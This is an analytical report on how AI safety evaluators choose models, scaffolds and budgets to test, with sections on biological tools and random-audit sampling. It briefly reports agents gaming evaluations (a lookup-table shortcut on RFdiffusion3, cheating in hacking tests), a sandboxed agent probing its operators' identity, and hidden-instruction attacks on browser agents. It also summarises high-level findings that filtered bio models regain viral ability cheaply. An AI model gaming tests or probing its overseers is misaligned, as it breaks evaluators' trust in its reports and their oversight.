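Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but people can also change what a model can do by putting the same weights in a different scaffold, which many programmers call a harness. Two companies can build very different agents this way, so an evaluator's published score for a model's work as an agent applies only to the configuration the evaluator chose.

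### What a scaffold adds

The simplest common scaffold is ReAct. The model writes an action, such as a command for the computer. The scaffold carries out the action and shows the model the result, and the model then chooses its next action. This continues until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. Most other scaffolds add to this basic loop.

An agent's tools determine which actions it can take. For example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user provides a Drive tool, a browser with login details, or a way to run code with the right credentials (Stein, 2026, *How are AI agents used?*).

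A scaffold has to manage the model's memory because a long job soon fills the context window. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of a scaffold on 169 programming tasks, with a window of 20,480 tokens. One version gave the model the whole conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled, and intervened when the work became repetitive or stalled. The same model completed 43 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Leading models have windows of 200,000 tokens or more, so they would probably gain less on tasks of this length.

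*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that agents' repairs succeed when the scaffold returns a usable signal about what went wrong. Agents that check their finished work against criteria they made up often miss real errors.

A scaffold can also let the model try again. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI study by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), allowed models to submit many answers within one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, this raised scores by 25 points when the scaffold told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it didn't. Hackers often get this kind of feedback automatically, because an attack on a computer either works or fails. They can also start over, which would help with a model like Kimi K3. It completed UK AISI's long network attack in one run out of ten.

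Some scaffolds divide the work among several sub-agents. In METR's Triframe, one sub-agent suggests a strategy before every action, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a simple main loop but can start sub-agents to search code or plan the next steps.

### What testers usually run

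Evaluators mostly use simple scaffolds. For its report on V4 Pro, CAISI used the ReAct agent built into Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. It allowed a million weighted tokens per task for hacking challenges and PortBench, and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified, with some kinds of token counting more than others. McFadyen and colleagues also used a ReAct-style scaffold, and METR uses either ReAct or Triframe for most of its measurements. Testing models in a shared scaffold can understate the abilities of those that work much better in other software, so it is important to know how common such models are.

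### The same model in different scaffolds

Some published score differences between scaffolds are large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified for Grok 4 in xAI's own scaffold over a general one. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. Changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points.

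*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the broadest comparisons, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. A specialised scaffold beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing published research, and in 11 of 12 on a test of fixing software. The best scaffold also depended on the model. On web tasks, Claude models did better with BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. One pairing of model and scaffold cost $1,577 to test and another cost $171, for scores only two points apart, but the pairings differed in both model and scaffold.

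Most comparisons of this kind rely on a single run of each model-scaffold pairing, so luck could explain some of the differences. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, checked this by running seven models in three popular coding scaffolds and then repeating runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, swapping the scaffold changed a median of 13% of task outcomes, the same as rerunning an unchanged set-up. On a larger set of tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in 8 of 12 comparisons.

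They also found exceptions. With one Qwen model, the scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because it did not continue responses that had hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 60% of the hard tasks, while one of the others solved 46%. The odds of success differ by a factor of about 1.8, or roughly 100 points on the scale CAISI uses for its ability scores. CAISI gave V4 Pro a margin of error of 28 points on that scale. An evaluator who chose the wrong scaffold for a model could therefore make an error several times larger than the published margin.

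METR (2026) tested the common suspicion that commercial coding agents must be better than an evaluator's own software, in this case ReAct and Triframe. It measured time horizons, which are the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. METR ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and Triframe. It then repeatedly resampled the results to see how much they depended on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of the resamples (50.7%), and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

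The commercial agents may have been at a disadvantage, because companies design them for a user who checks in now and then. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help, though no user was present to respond. METR also thought it had adapted the two products only roughly, and that minor changes might moderately improve their scores. But it found no sign of the big advantage critics expected.

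Evidence is mixed on whether the scaffold affects how models rank. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that three models kept the same order in all three scaffold settings on long AI research tasks, but *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can reverse the order of models within a benchmark. Reversals are most likely between models with similar scores. They would rarely matter for deciding which model to test first, but could matter a great deal if a danger threshold lay between the two scores.

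Scaffolds differ much more in token use than in success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, but one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. An attacker with a fixed budget would care about this difference, which a table of success rates doesn't show.

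On programming tasks, a well-made general scaffold usually gives results close to those of other scaffolds, though occasionally the difference is large. The evidence on hacking is weaker, because only six of Vats and Golev's tasks concerned security and no scaffold solved more than 17% of them.

### How much the budget matters

The number of tokens an agent may use can change its results more than the choice between two good scaffolds. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with Irregular, reports that agents solved about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks only after testers raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In the institute's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is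 about 5.4 points per doubling, so gaining another 5.4 points would require a limit of 100 million tokens.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* extended this work to other fields. For hacking, it estimated the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when the institute described it in May. But results on the institute's 32-step network attack, which takes an expert 20 hours, also suggest that larger budgets help, since no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

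According to UK AISI, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A tight token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including the sustained attacks that most worry evaluators.

Newer models also make better use of extra tokens. UK AISI found that the trend in hacking ability over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. It had earlier estimated that the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months, and a trend 60% steeper than that would mean a doubling about every three months.

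This makes CAISI's limit of a million weighted tokens look low for hacking, although weighted and ordinary tokens are not directly comparable. CAISI probably understated what both V4 Pro and its American rivals could do. Its estimate of the gap between them is less clearly wrong, because when UK AISI compared open and closed models, it found the same matches at 2.5 million tokens as at 50 million.

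More tokens don't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much scores rose beyond the budgets that testers typically allow.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Typical limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
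| TerminalBench | work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | fixing software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual token limits are already generous. When UK AISI started from a lower limit of a million tokens and raised it to 10 million, software scores rose by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, the usual limit is small, but scores still levelled off within it. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. METR (2026) suggests reporting a plain score if extra spending hardly changes it, and otherwise using a measure that takes spending into account.

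How much a larger budget helps also depends on the scaffold. To use 50 million tokens, UK AISI's agents needed a tool that condensed their earlier work to fit in the context window. Without it, much of that budget might have been useless. The institute acknowledged that it could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

### The price of testing every combination

Suppose an evaluator wants to try 10 models in 5 scaffolds at 3 budgets, on 70 tasks, with 10 attempts at each. That makes

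10 × 5 × 3 × 70 × 10 = 105,000 runs.

UK AISI's hacking runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. At $10 a run, testing the whole grid for this one kind of danger would cost $1.05 million. That is about 1% of UK AISI's annual funding but 7% to 10.5% of CAISI's.

The evaluator could save most of this money by running every task only at the largest of the three budgets and recording how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded. This would reduce the grid to 35,000 runs and the cost to about $350,000. McFadyen and colleagues draw their curves this way. The method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit, which may not be true if the scaffold shows the agent how many tokens are left, as METR's versions of Claude Code and Codex did.

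The cost also depends on the model. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI put the cost per task at $0.28 for V4 Pro and $15.17 for Opus 4.6. If each figure covers a single attempt, 35,000 runs would cost about $10,000 with V4 Pro and $530,000 with Opus 4.6. Running the long network attack ten times for each of the 50 pairings of model and scaffold would cost at most about $42,500, even if every model were as expensive as Opus 4.6. The evaluator would learn more about sustained attacks from these runs than from the 70 short tasks, but in only one scenario.

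None of these sums includes staff time. Staff have to look through the records, because a model may have succeeded by cheating or failed because of a fault in the software. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. METR had to rescore some of its coding runs because the scoring program had rejected correct answers that contained stray spaces or line breaks.

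Scaffolds also change quickly. Liu and Han note that popular ones have more than two releases a day, so a full grid would be out of date before anyone finished it. But they cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, which found no significant improvement when the model stayed the same. A major new agent framework is a good reason to test a model again, but a routine update probably isn't.

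### Agents as products

Most people use agents as finished products, not in an evaluator's scaffold. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Only four had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 of the 30, the developer disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23, the researchers found no information about outside testing.

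The researchers relied on public information, and only four companies sent substantive corrections, so some products may have been tested privately. The index also leaves out small products and those for a single field, such as legal work. Their documentation may well be worse, since the fullest safety reports in the index came from the largest companies.

UK AISI has studied agents' tools to learn what agents do. Stein collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools for software development and IT made up 67% of the collection and 90% of downloads. Tools that act on the outside world, such as by editing files or sending emails, grew from about a quarter of downloads to 65%. UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, adds that the number of servers offering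 payment tools rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein had download figures for only 42,498 of the tools and could not see whether agents used them. The data also exclude companies' private tools. Still, the heavy use for programming suggests that testers' usual coding tasks are relevant to much of what agents do. Payments are a growing exception, and a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

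#### Old models in new products

A selection list made up of model names can miss changes in the software around a model. Suppose an evaluator tests a model in January, using ReAct and a command line. In October, another company starts selling an agent that uses the same model to read customers' email, browse the web and make payments. Because the model is not new, the evaluator's list already marks it as tested. But the January test did not examine whether a stranger could make the agent transfer money by emailing the customer hidden instructions.

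Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, is an example of this problem. Staufer and colleagues found that it works with very little human supervision once it has a request, and that security researchers had discovered ways to slip it commands through a web page. Staufer's team found no published safety tests of Comet itself, by Perplexity or anyone else.

Responsibility is even more divided for agents that businesses assemble themselves. HubSpot, which makes business software, lets customers build agents from templates that run on OpenAI's models. OpenAI controls the model, HubSpot controls the scaffold, and the customer decides what the agent does and which actions need approval. HubSpot can't foresee everything customers will do with their agents, and they can't inspect the model those agents run on. HubSpot hired a firm to test the product's security but didn't publish the method or results.

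Evaluators can select an agent instead of a model. In April 2026, UK AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, who one of the operators was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place. New tools can also be an early sign of what agents will soon do. Stein found an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added its own and eight months before OpenAI did.

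### When one good scaffold is enough

Evaluators can reasonably reply that nearly all the products in the index run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Testing those models in a strong standard scaffold with a generous budget gives a fair idea of the most that any product built on them can do. A company that adds a calendar and a payment tool is unlikely to make the underlying model much better at hacking.

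METR's comparison supports this reply, as does *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026). That study's ReAct agent was carefully made but not tuned for particular tasks. It matched or exceeded the developers' own published scores, within the margin of error, in 61 of 66 cases, so one good scaffold may be enough for many benchmarks.

Strictly speaking, though, any such result is only a lower bound, as McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge about their own. It can serve as an upper estimate only if the evaluator adds a margin for what better software could achieve. The coding comparisons suggest that 5 points would often be enough, but some pairings would need 15 or more. No fixed margin is safe if the score is still rising when the model runs out of tokens.

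The estimate can also fail when developers train a model to work in particular software. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. Developers increasingly sell a model together with its own coding agent, so a standard scaffold could understate these models' abilities more than others'. An evaluator could check by running a sample of tasks in the developer's own agent. A general scaffold with a command line could also understate models' abilities in fields that need special tools, such as laboratory software, because it may not include them.

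Even a perfect estimate of ability would not show how a product behaves. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that used the wrong credit card when booking flights, a mistake that a benchmark may score the same as a harmless failure. A product's scaffold partly determines whether it makes such mistakes and whether it asks the customer before paying, so testing the same model in ReAct can't show whether the product does either.

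## Specialised models in biology and other fields

A protein language model learns from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as the model behind a chatbot learns from text. It can estimate how a mutation will affect a protein, and related models can design new proteins, but it can't answer an ordinary question in English. It would score close to zero on the coding, science and hacking tests that evaluators use to compare general-purpose models, so an evaluator working down from the top of a general ranking would never reach it.

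Ranking models by training compute doesn't help evaluators pick out specialised models to test. The largest model trained for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) has 3 billion weights and learned from about 315 billion tokens. That comes to about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At the paper's assumed chip rental prices, the training run would cost roughly $19,000.

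Size also does not reliably show which biological models are most capable. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* concludes that progress in the field depends more on data than on compute. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological models on specific tasks.

Evaluators also have no refusals to test in biological models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that these models cannot recognise a user's intent or turn down a request. Protection has to come from other measures, such as limits on who can use the model or what data it is trained on.

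These models are still far from designing a weapon on request. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found them limited in predicting how pathogens cause disease, and the models' designs usually need extensive laboratory screening. But they could help someone who already has other skills, so biosecurity researchers want evaluators to look at them.

The UK AI Safety Institute's (AISI's) 2024 definition of advanced AI included highly capable narrow models, but according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has mainly evaluated general-purpose language models. On 26 October 2026 it announced two studies of biological AI. One examines a common safeguard, using models the researchers trained themselves, and the other tests whether general-purpose agents can rebuild biological tools. Neither study assesses the safety of a particular released biological model.

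### How many biological models anyone has assessed

Epoch AI counted 1,196 models released since September 2024. The total includes some frontier language models, which account for more than half of the recorded safety work. The model counts below are estimates based on Epoch AI's percentages.

| Documented practice | Share of all models | Number of models | Number excluding frontier language models |
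|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 2.5% | 30 | 12 |
| Test for dangerous abilities | 2.3% | 28 | 9 |
| Any safeguard | 3.2% | 38 | 17 |

These figures may be slightly low because Epoch AI used language models to find and read most of the papers, and its staff checked every entry that reported a safeguard but not every entry that didn't. Epoch AI also had little information about models that drug companies keep private. Many of the 1,196 models are probably harmless, so the low percentages don't mean that over a thousand dangerous models have gone untested. Evaluators first need to work out which models are dangerous enough to be worth testing.

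For their Global Risk Index, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, surveyed AI-enabled biological tools. They found 1,131 in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and narrowed them to 57 state-of-the-art ones, according to Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. They scored each on its abilities relevant to misuse and on how mature and available it was. They rated 13 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. More than 60% of the red tools, so at least eight, are open source.

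A list of 13 tools is short enough for evaluators to work through, and it ranks them by the danger in question instead of by general ability. But it can become outdated quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore building an observatory that will search for new tools automatically and use a language model to screen their technical descriptions before experts review them. This screening might still miss a tool with a vague or misleading description.

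### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Since users can remove the filters from an open-weight model, some developers of biological models leave dangerous data out of training instead. Evo 2, a model of DNA, and the open version of ESM3, a protein model, were both trained without certain viral sequences. An evaluator who has only the released model can't easily tell how much this reduced its abilities, because there is no unfiltered version to compare it with.

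Maiwald and colleagues made both versions. They used the design of ESM-2, the model that other developers in Epoch AI's database most often fine-tune, and trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained some on all the data and others on data filtered at different levels of strictness. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the entries), while the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

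The filtered models, which were trained without viral proteins, became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. The loss was greater in larger models. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. Unfiltered models improved considerably from the smallest size to the largest. The filtered models made only 36% of that improvement on viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), but 99% of it on the rest. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and the researchers found almost none for some other families, so a good average result could hide large gaps in the protection.

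When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, almost all the lost ability returned. The most expensive case took between $47 and $79 of computing, less than half a per cent of the compute used in the original training. The cost rose with the size of the model, so filtering might be a more serious obstacle in a much larger one.

The estimate leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the data. The researchers also trained each model only once and used a single design, which performs relatively poorly on viral proteins even without a filter. They scored the model's predictions, and nobody has yet worked out how a change in those scores affects the risk of harm. Even so, an evaluator should not drop an open-weight model from its list just because the developer filtered the training data. Scale, an AI data company, and several universities and non-profits similarly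 found that harmful knowledge may persist in filtered models and that common techniques can recover it.

The study offers some support for controlling access to the data itself. The models became good at predicting a family of viruses only after training on sequences from that family.

### Rebuilding a tool from its description

Some developers describe a biological tool in a paper but keep the tool private, either to sell it or to prevent misuse. UK AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, studied how much protection this gives. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four general-purpose models, working as coding agents, could rebuild three published tools. The models were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T. A fifth model, Claude Fable 5, refused.

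Each agent had 12 hours, one mid-range graphics chip, training data and no internet access. It received either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool, and had three attempts under each condition, for 72 attempts in all. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool on one measure, as a percentage of the original's result.

| Tool | What it does | Agents' average scores with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
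|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed closed-source tool | Designs molecules | 99–101% | $13 |
| ProteinMPNN | Finds a sequence for a given protein shape | 77–110% | $19 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Generates protein structures | 0–23%, excluding GPT-5.6 Sol | $31 |

An agent could score above 100% without building a better tool, because it could concentrate on the one measure that was scored. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged almost 100% on RFdiffusion3 by returning known structures from a lookup table instead of rebuilding the tool, as the task required. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have reported that an agent could rebuild RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three tools.

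The failures on RFdiffusion3 are also hard to interpret. When the researchers ran the tool's own training code for 12 hours on the same kind of chip, the resulting model also scored zero. The agents may have lacked the skill, or the task may have been impossible with so little computing power.

The agents may have partly reproduced ProteinMPNN, published in 2022, from memory. A language model that read the records found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts, compared with only 3 of 24 for the tool whose code has never been public. The results for that tool are therefore better evidence that agents can work from a description, although it was also the simplest of the three and almost every attempt at it scored near the maximum.

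Giving the agents the full paper instead of the abstract raised their average on ProteinMPNN from 84.5% to 92.2% and made no consistent difference on the other tools. Publishing less about a method may therefore protect it only slightly. The study provides less evidence about withholding data, because the researchers gave every agent the data it needed.

### Testing an agent and a tool together

An evaluator might reasonably give a biological tool low priority because only experts can operate it, and rate a general-purpose agent as fairly safe because it can't design proteins well by itself. Both judgements could be correct and still miss the danger if the agent can operate the tool for a novice, or build a replacement for a tool that its developer has restricted. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers of general-purpose agents, warned in *Frontier AI Agents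 and Biological Tools* that the combination may have abilities "not readily apparent when either is evaluated in isolation".

UK AISI's two studies are also more worrying together than separately. Fine-tuning a filtered model takes little computing power but some skill in machine learning, and the second study found that agents have a good deal of that skill. Neither study tested whether an agent could restore what a filter had removed. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that evaluations test this.

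RAND has tested the early stages of such a combination. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, asked agents based on seven models to answer 61 questions about which tool suits a given job. Many agents scored around 80% on questions about a tool's function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The researchers then asked the agents to carry out simple exercises with two tools rated high priority in the Global Risk Index.

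The agents could often run the tools, but most did so inconsistently, and many failures came from mishandling data. Adding biological detail to the request did not reliably help. The closed-weight models often refused, or their developers' filters stopped them, especially on tasks involving viral proteins, so their full ability remains unknown. The study included no laboratory work and did not check whether any of the designed proteins would function, so it is evidence only about operating software, not about making anything dangerous.

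Pairing seven models with the 57 tools in the Index gives 399 combinations, too many to test even before counting different scaffolds. Limiting the tools to the 13 rated red leaves 91 pairs. Lee and colleagues covered 14 pairs in their exercises and could choose the tools sensibly because the Index already existed.

### Cloned voices and companion chatbots

General rankings also leave out voice-cloning services and companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship or romance. These products can do harm without being especially capable. The harm depends more on how many people use the product, how vulnerable they are, and what checks the company has in place.

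Short tests can easily miss this kind of harm. Suppose a companion chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a distressed user in one of 10,000 conversations. A tester who held 500 typical conversations would have about a 5% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), but a service with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 dangerous replies in that time. The tester would do better to simulate distressed users or ask the company for its complaint records.

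UK AISI does some work on these harms, usually starting from a type of harm or a willing partner rather than a ranking of models. In June 2026 it published RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. The test covers text and speech in five languages and draws on the ways real users ask the question. Earlier in the year, the institute published a method for measuring how much models help with three kinds of complex fraud and cybercrime. The method covers only text-based models, so it would not cover a voice-cloning product, though the institute has a partnership with ElevenLabs that concerns voices. As of late October, no title or summary on the institute's blog named a companion chatbot.

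## Designing a better way to choose

No evaluator can close all of these gaps at once, because testing a companion chatbot or a protein model leaves less time for testing the next flagship. But it can look for the tests that would prevent the most harm for the time they take.

To state the problem exactly, call a test t, its cost c(t), and the harm it would prevent on average v(t). An evaluator with a budget B wants the set of tests that makes

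Σ v(t) as large as possible, while Σ c(t) ≤ B.

A test here means one method applied to one configuration, so a light test and a deep test of the same model are separate candidates. If each test takes only a small part of the budget, the evaluator can get close to the best set by ranking the candidates by v/c and working down the list. The evaluator has to update the ranking after each result because tests overlap. For example, a worst-case test of an open-weight model leaves less to learn from testing its fine-tuned copies.

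### A priority score

Nobody can observe v directly, but an evaluator can estimate it from four simpler guesses and divide by the cost:

score = (p × h × m × d) / c

- p is the chance that the model is dangerous in the way the test looks for.
- h is its reach, measured as the harm a dangerous model would do in a month.
- m is its irreversibility, measured as the number of months the harm would continue without the test.
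- d is the chance that a bad result would change somebody's decision in time to prevent the harm.
- c is the cost in tester-weeks, each being one person's work for a week.

The table applies the score to three invented candidates, with harm in arbitrary units.

| Candidate | p | h | m | d | c | Harm prevented | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed flagship, just released | 30% | 100 | 2 | 50% | 12 | 30 | 2.5 |
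| Open model due in two weeks | 20% | 30 | 24 | 20% | 8 | 28.8 | 3.6 |
| Popular derivative, already public | 10% | 5 | 24 | 10% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The flagship has the most users and the highest chance of being dangerous, but its developer would probably notice the misuse and fix the model within two months anyway. The open model would do less harm each month, but the harm would continue for two years because nobody could recall the model. The open model therefore comes first for testing, even though a bad result has only a 20% chance of persuading its developer to delay release. A bad result for the derivative might get one download page removed, but people who already had the model would keep it.

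The open model's score depends heavily on timing. Once its weights are released, d might fall from 20% to 2%, which would lower the score to 0.36, below the derivative's.

These scores are too rough to decide between models that score closely. If the flagship's reach were 200 instead of 100, its score would be 5.0 and it would rank first. Following the ranking can also leave tester time unused when each test takes a large share of the budget. With 14 tester-weeks, an evaluator going strictly by score would test the open model, have too little time left for the flagship, and test the derivative instead, preventing 30 units of harm in total. Testing the flagship and the derivative would use all 14 weeks and prevent 31.2.

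Evaluators tend to neglect d, perhaps because it depends on other people. They can raise it by agreeing in advance on what will happen after a bad result. In 2024 the AI Security Institute said it eventually wanted to define danger thresholds, decide beforehand which test results would count as crossing them, and tie each threshold to particular actions. If three earlier tests have already shown that a model is dangerous, a fourth usually has a low d, however alarming the model is.

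Including d also gives developers a reason to ignore evaluators, because a developer known for doing so would get a lower d, and therefore fewer tests, than one that listens. An evaluator can reduce this problem by counting everyone who might act on the result, including customers, download sites, regulators and people who defend computer networks. It can also choose some models without using the score.

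### What targeting cannot show

An evaluator that always tests the highest-scoring models finds out whether those models are dangerous, but learns nothing about the ones it skips. Suppose it estimates that small models from unknown developers have a 1% chance of being dangerous, and a new training method then raises the true figure to 5%. The evaluator will keep skipping these models, so it will have no test results showing that its estimate is too low, however many of the highest-scoring models it tests.

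Choosing some models by lot solves this, as long as the evaluator knows each model's chance of selection. It can then estimate the number of dangerous models among all releases, tested or not:

estimated total = Σ y/π

The sum covers only the models the evaluator tested. For each one, y is 1 if the model proved dangerous and 0 if it didn't, and π is the chance the model had of being selected. A dangerous model with a one in 40 chance of selection adds 40 to the estimate because it represents about 40 models like it, while a dangerous model that was certain to be tested adds only 1. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is unbiased, which means its average over all the samples the evaluator could have drawn equals the true number of dangerous models.

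The estimator works only if every model has some chance of being selected. A model used only inside a company has no chance, so the estimate leaves it out. Weak tests also make the estimate too low, because a dangerous model that passes counts as 0.

### How the American tax authority does it

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has faced the same problem for decades. It can audit only a small share of tax returns, but it wants to recover as much unpaid tax as possible and also has to estimate how much tax people fail to pay overall. It therefore runs targeted audits of returns that look likely to understate the tax due, and a separate research programme that audits a random sample in much more detail.

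The random audits also improve the targeted ones. The IRS uses a score to help choose which returns to target, and it trains that score on the results of random audits, not targeted ones. Targeted audits alone would give it little information about the kinds of return that the score had always rated as safe.

In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to compare ways of combining the two aims. They took research audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were already known, and used each method to pick 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000.

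| How the method chose returns | Tax recovered | Bias in estimated average underpayment | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly the same, with about 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| At random, weighted towards risky returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
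| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Pure targeting recovered the most, but its lead over the two mixed methods was within the margin of error. Its estimate of the average underpayment was off by 16%, and choosing about 10% of cases at random reduced that bias by more than half.

The weighted method sorted returns into bands by predicted risk, drew more often from the riskier bands, and picked at random within each band. Each return had a known chance of selection, so the method could use the estimator above, and its bias almost disappeared. But its estimates had a standard deviation of 31%, so an agency that drew only one sample could still get an estimate far from the true value. Henderson and colleagues consider unbiased estimates essential for many public agencies. But an evaluator with a few dozen tests a year might reasonably accept some bias to get less variable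 estimates.

The IRS's experience also shows that random samples are easy to cut. *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), traces the research sample from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 in recent years, a reduction the IRS attributed to declining resources. For 2021, the IRS split the sample into 1,500 returns drawn so that every return had a chance of selection and 2,500 chosen for their likelihood of a large tax change. The research programme used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming a major tax credit for low earners, but the new design has included fewer than 500 a year.

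Results take years to arrive, too. Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the agency's latest projections still rest partly on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. The IRS has delayed its next update, and its chief executive has questioned how useful the estimates are. Johnson set up the agency's current research programme, so he has a stake in defending it, but the risk he describes is real. Random testing produces few dramatic findings, which makes it an obvious thing to cut when money is short.

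Even detailed audits miss a lot. The IRS's random audits implied that individuals underreported $145 billion of tax a year, but the agency raised the figure to $278 billion to allow for what its examiners probably missed. It makes this adjustment by comparing examiners with one another and estimating what a hypothetical best examiner would have found, so the adjustment doesn't account for anything that every examiner misses. In one pilot, a team that specialises in very wealthy taxpayers looked at the same returns as the usual examiners and generally picked out different problems.

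Two evaluators can easily test the same AI model, whereas IRS officials told GAO that they can't audit the same taxpayer twice to check the adjustment. But the IRS has a list of everyone who filed a return, and it separately estimates the tax lost from people who didn't file, at $63 billion for 2022. No evaluator has a complete list of AI models, or a comparable estimate for models that never appear in public.

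Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers. Developers of harmless models would have much less reason to make the same complaint about random tests, because most tests of released models require nothing from the developer.

### Sixty tests for a thousand releases

Evaluators can't run thousands of deep tests, so they have to decide whether it's worth using part of a small budget to test randomly chosen models. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, and an evaluator has the budget for 60 deep tests. For simplicity, assume the results of deep tests are always correct.

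| Type of release | Number | Share dangerous | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagships | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Mid-range models | 180 | 5% | 9 |
| Minor models | 800 | 1% | 8 |

If the evaluator tests the 60 highest-ranked models, it will cover all 20 flagships and 40 of the mid-range models. Assuming that rank is unrelated to danger within the mid-range, it will find on average 12 of the 27 dangerous models (10 flagships and 2 mid-range models).

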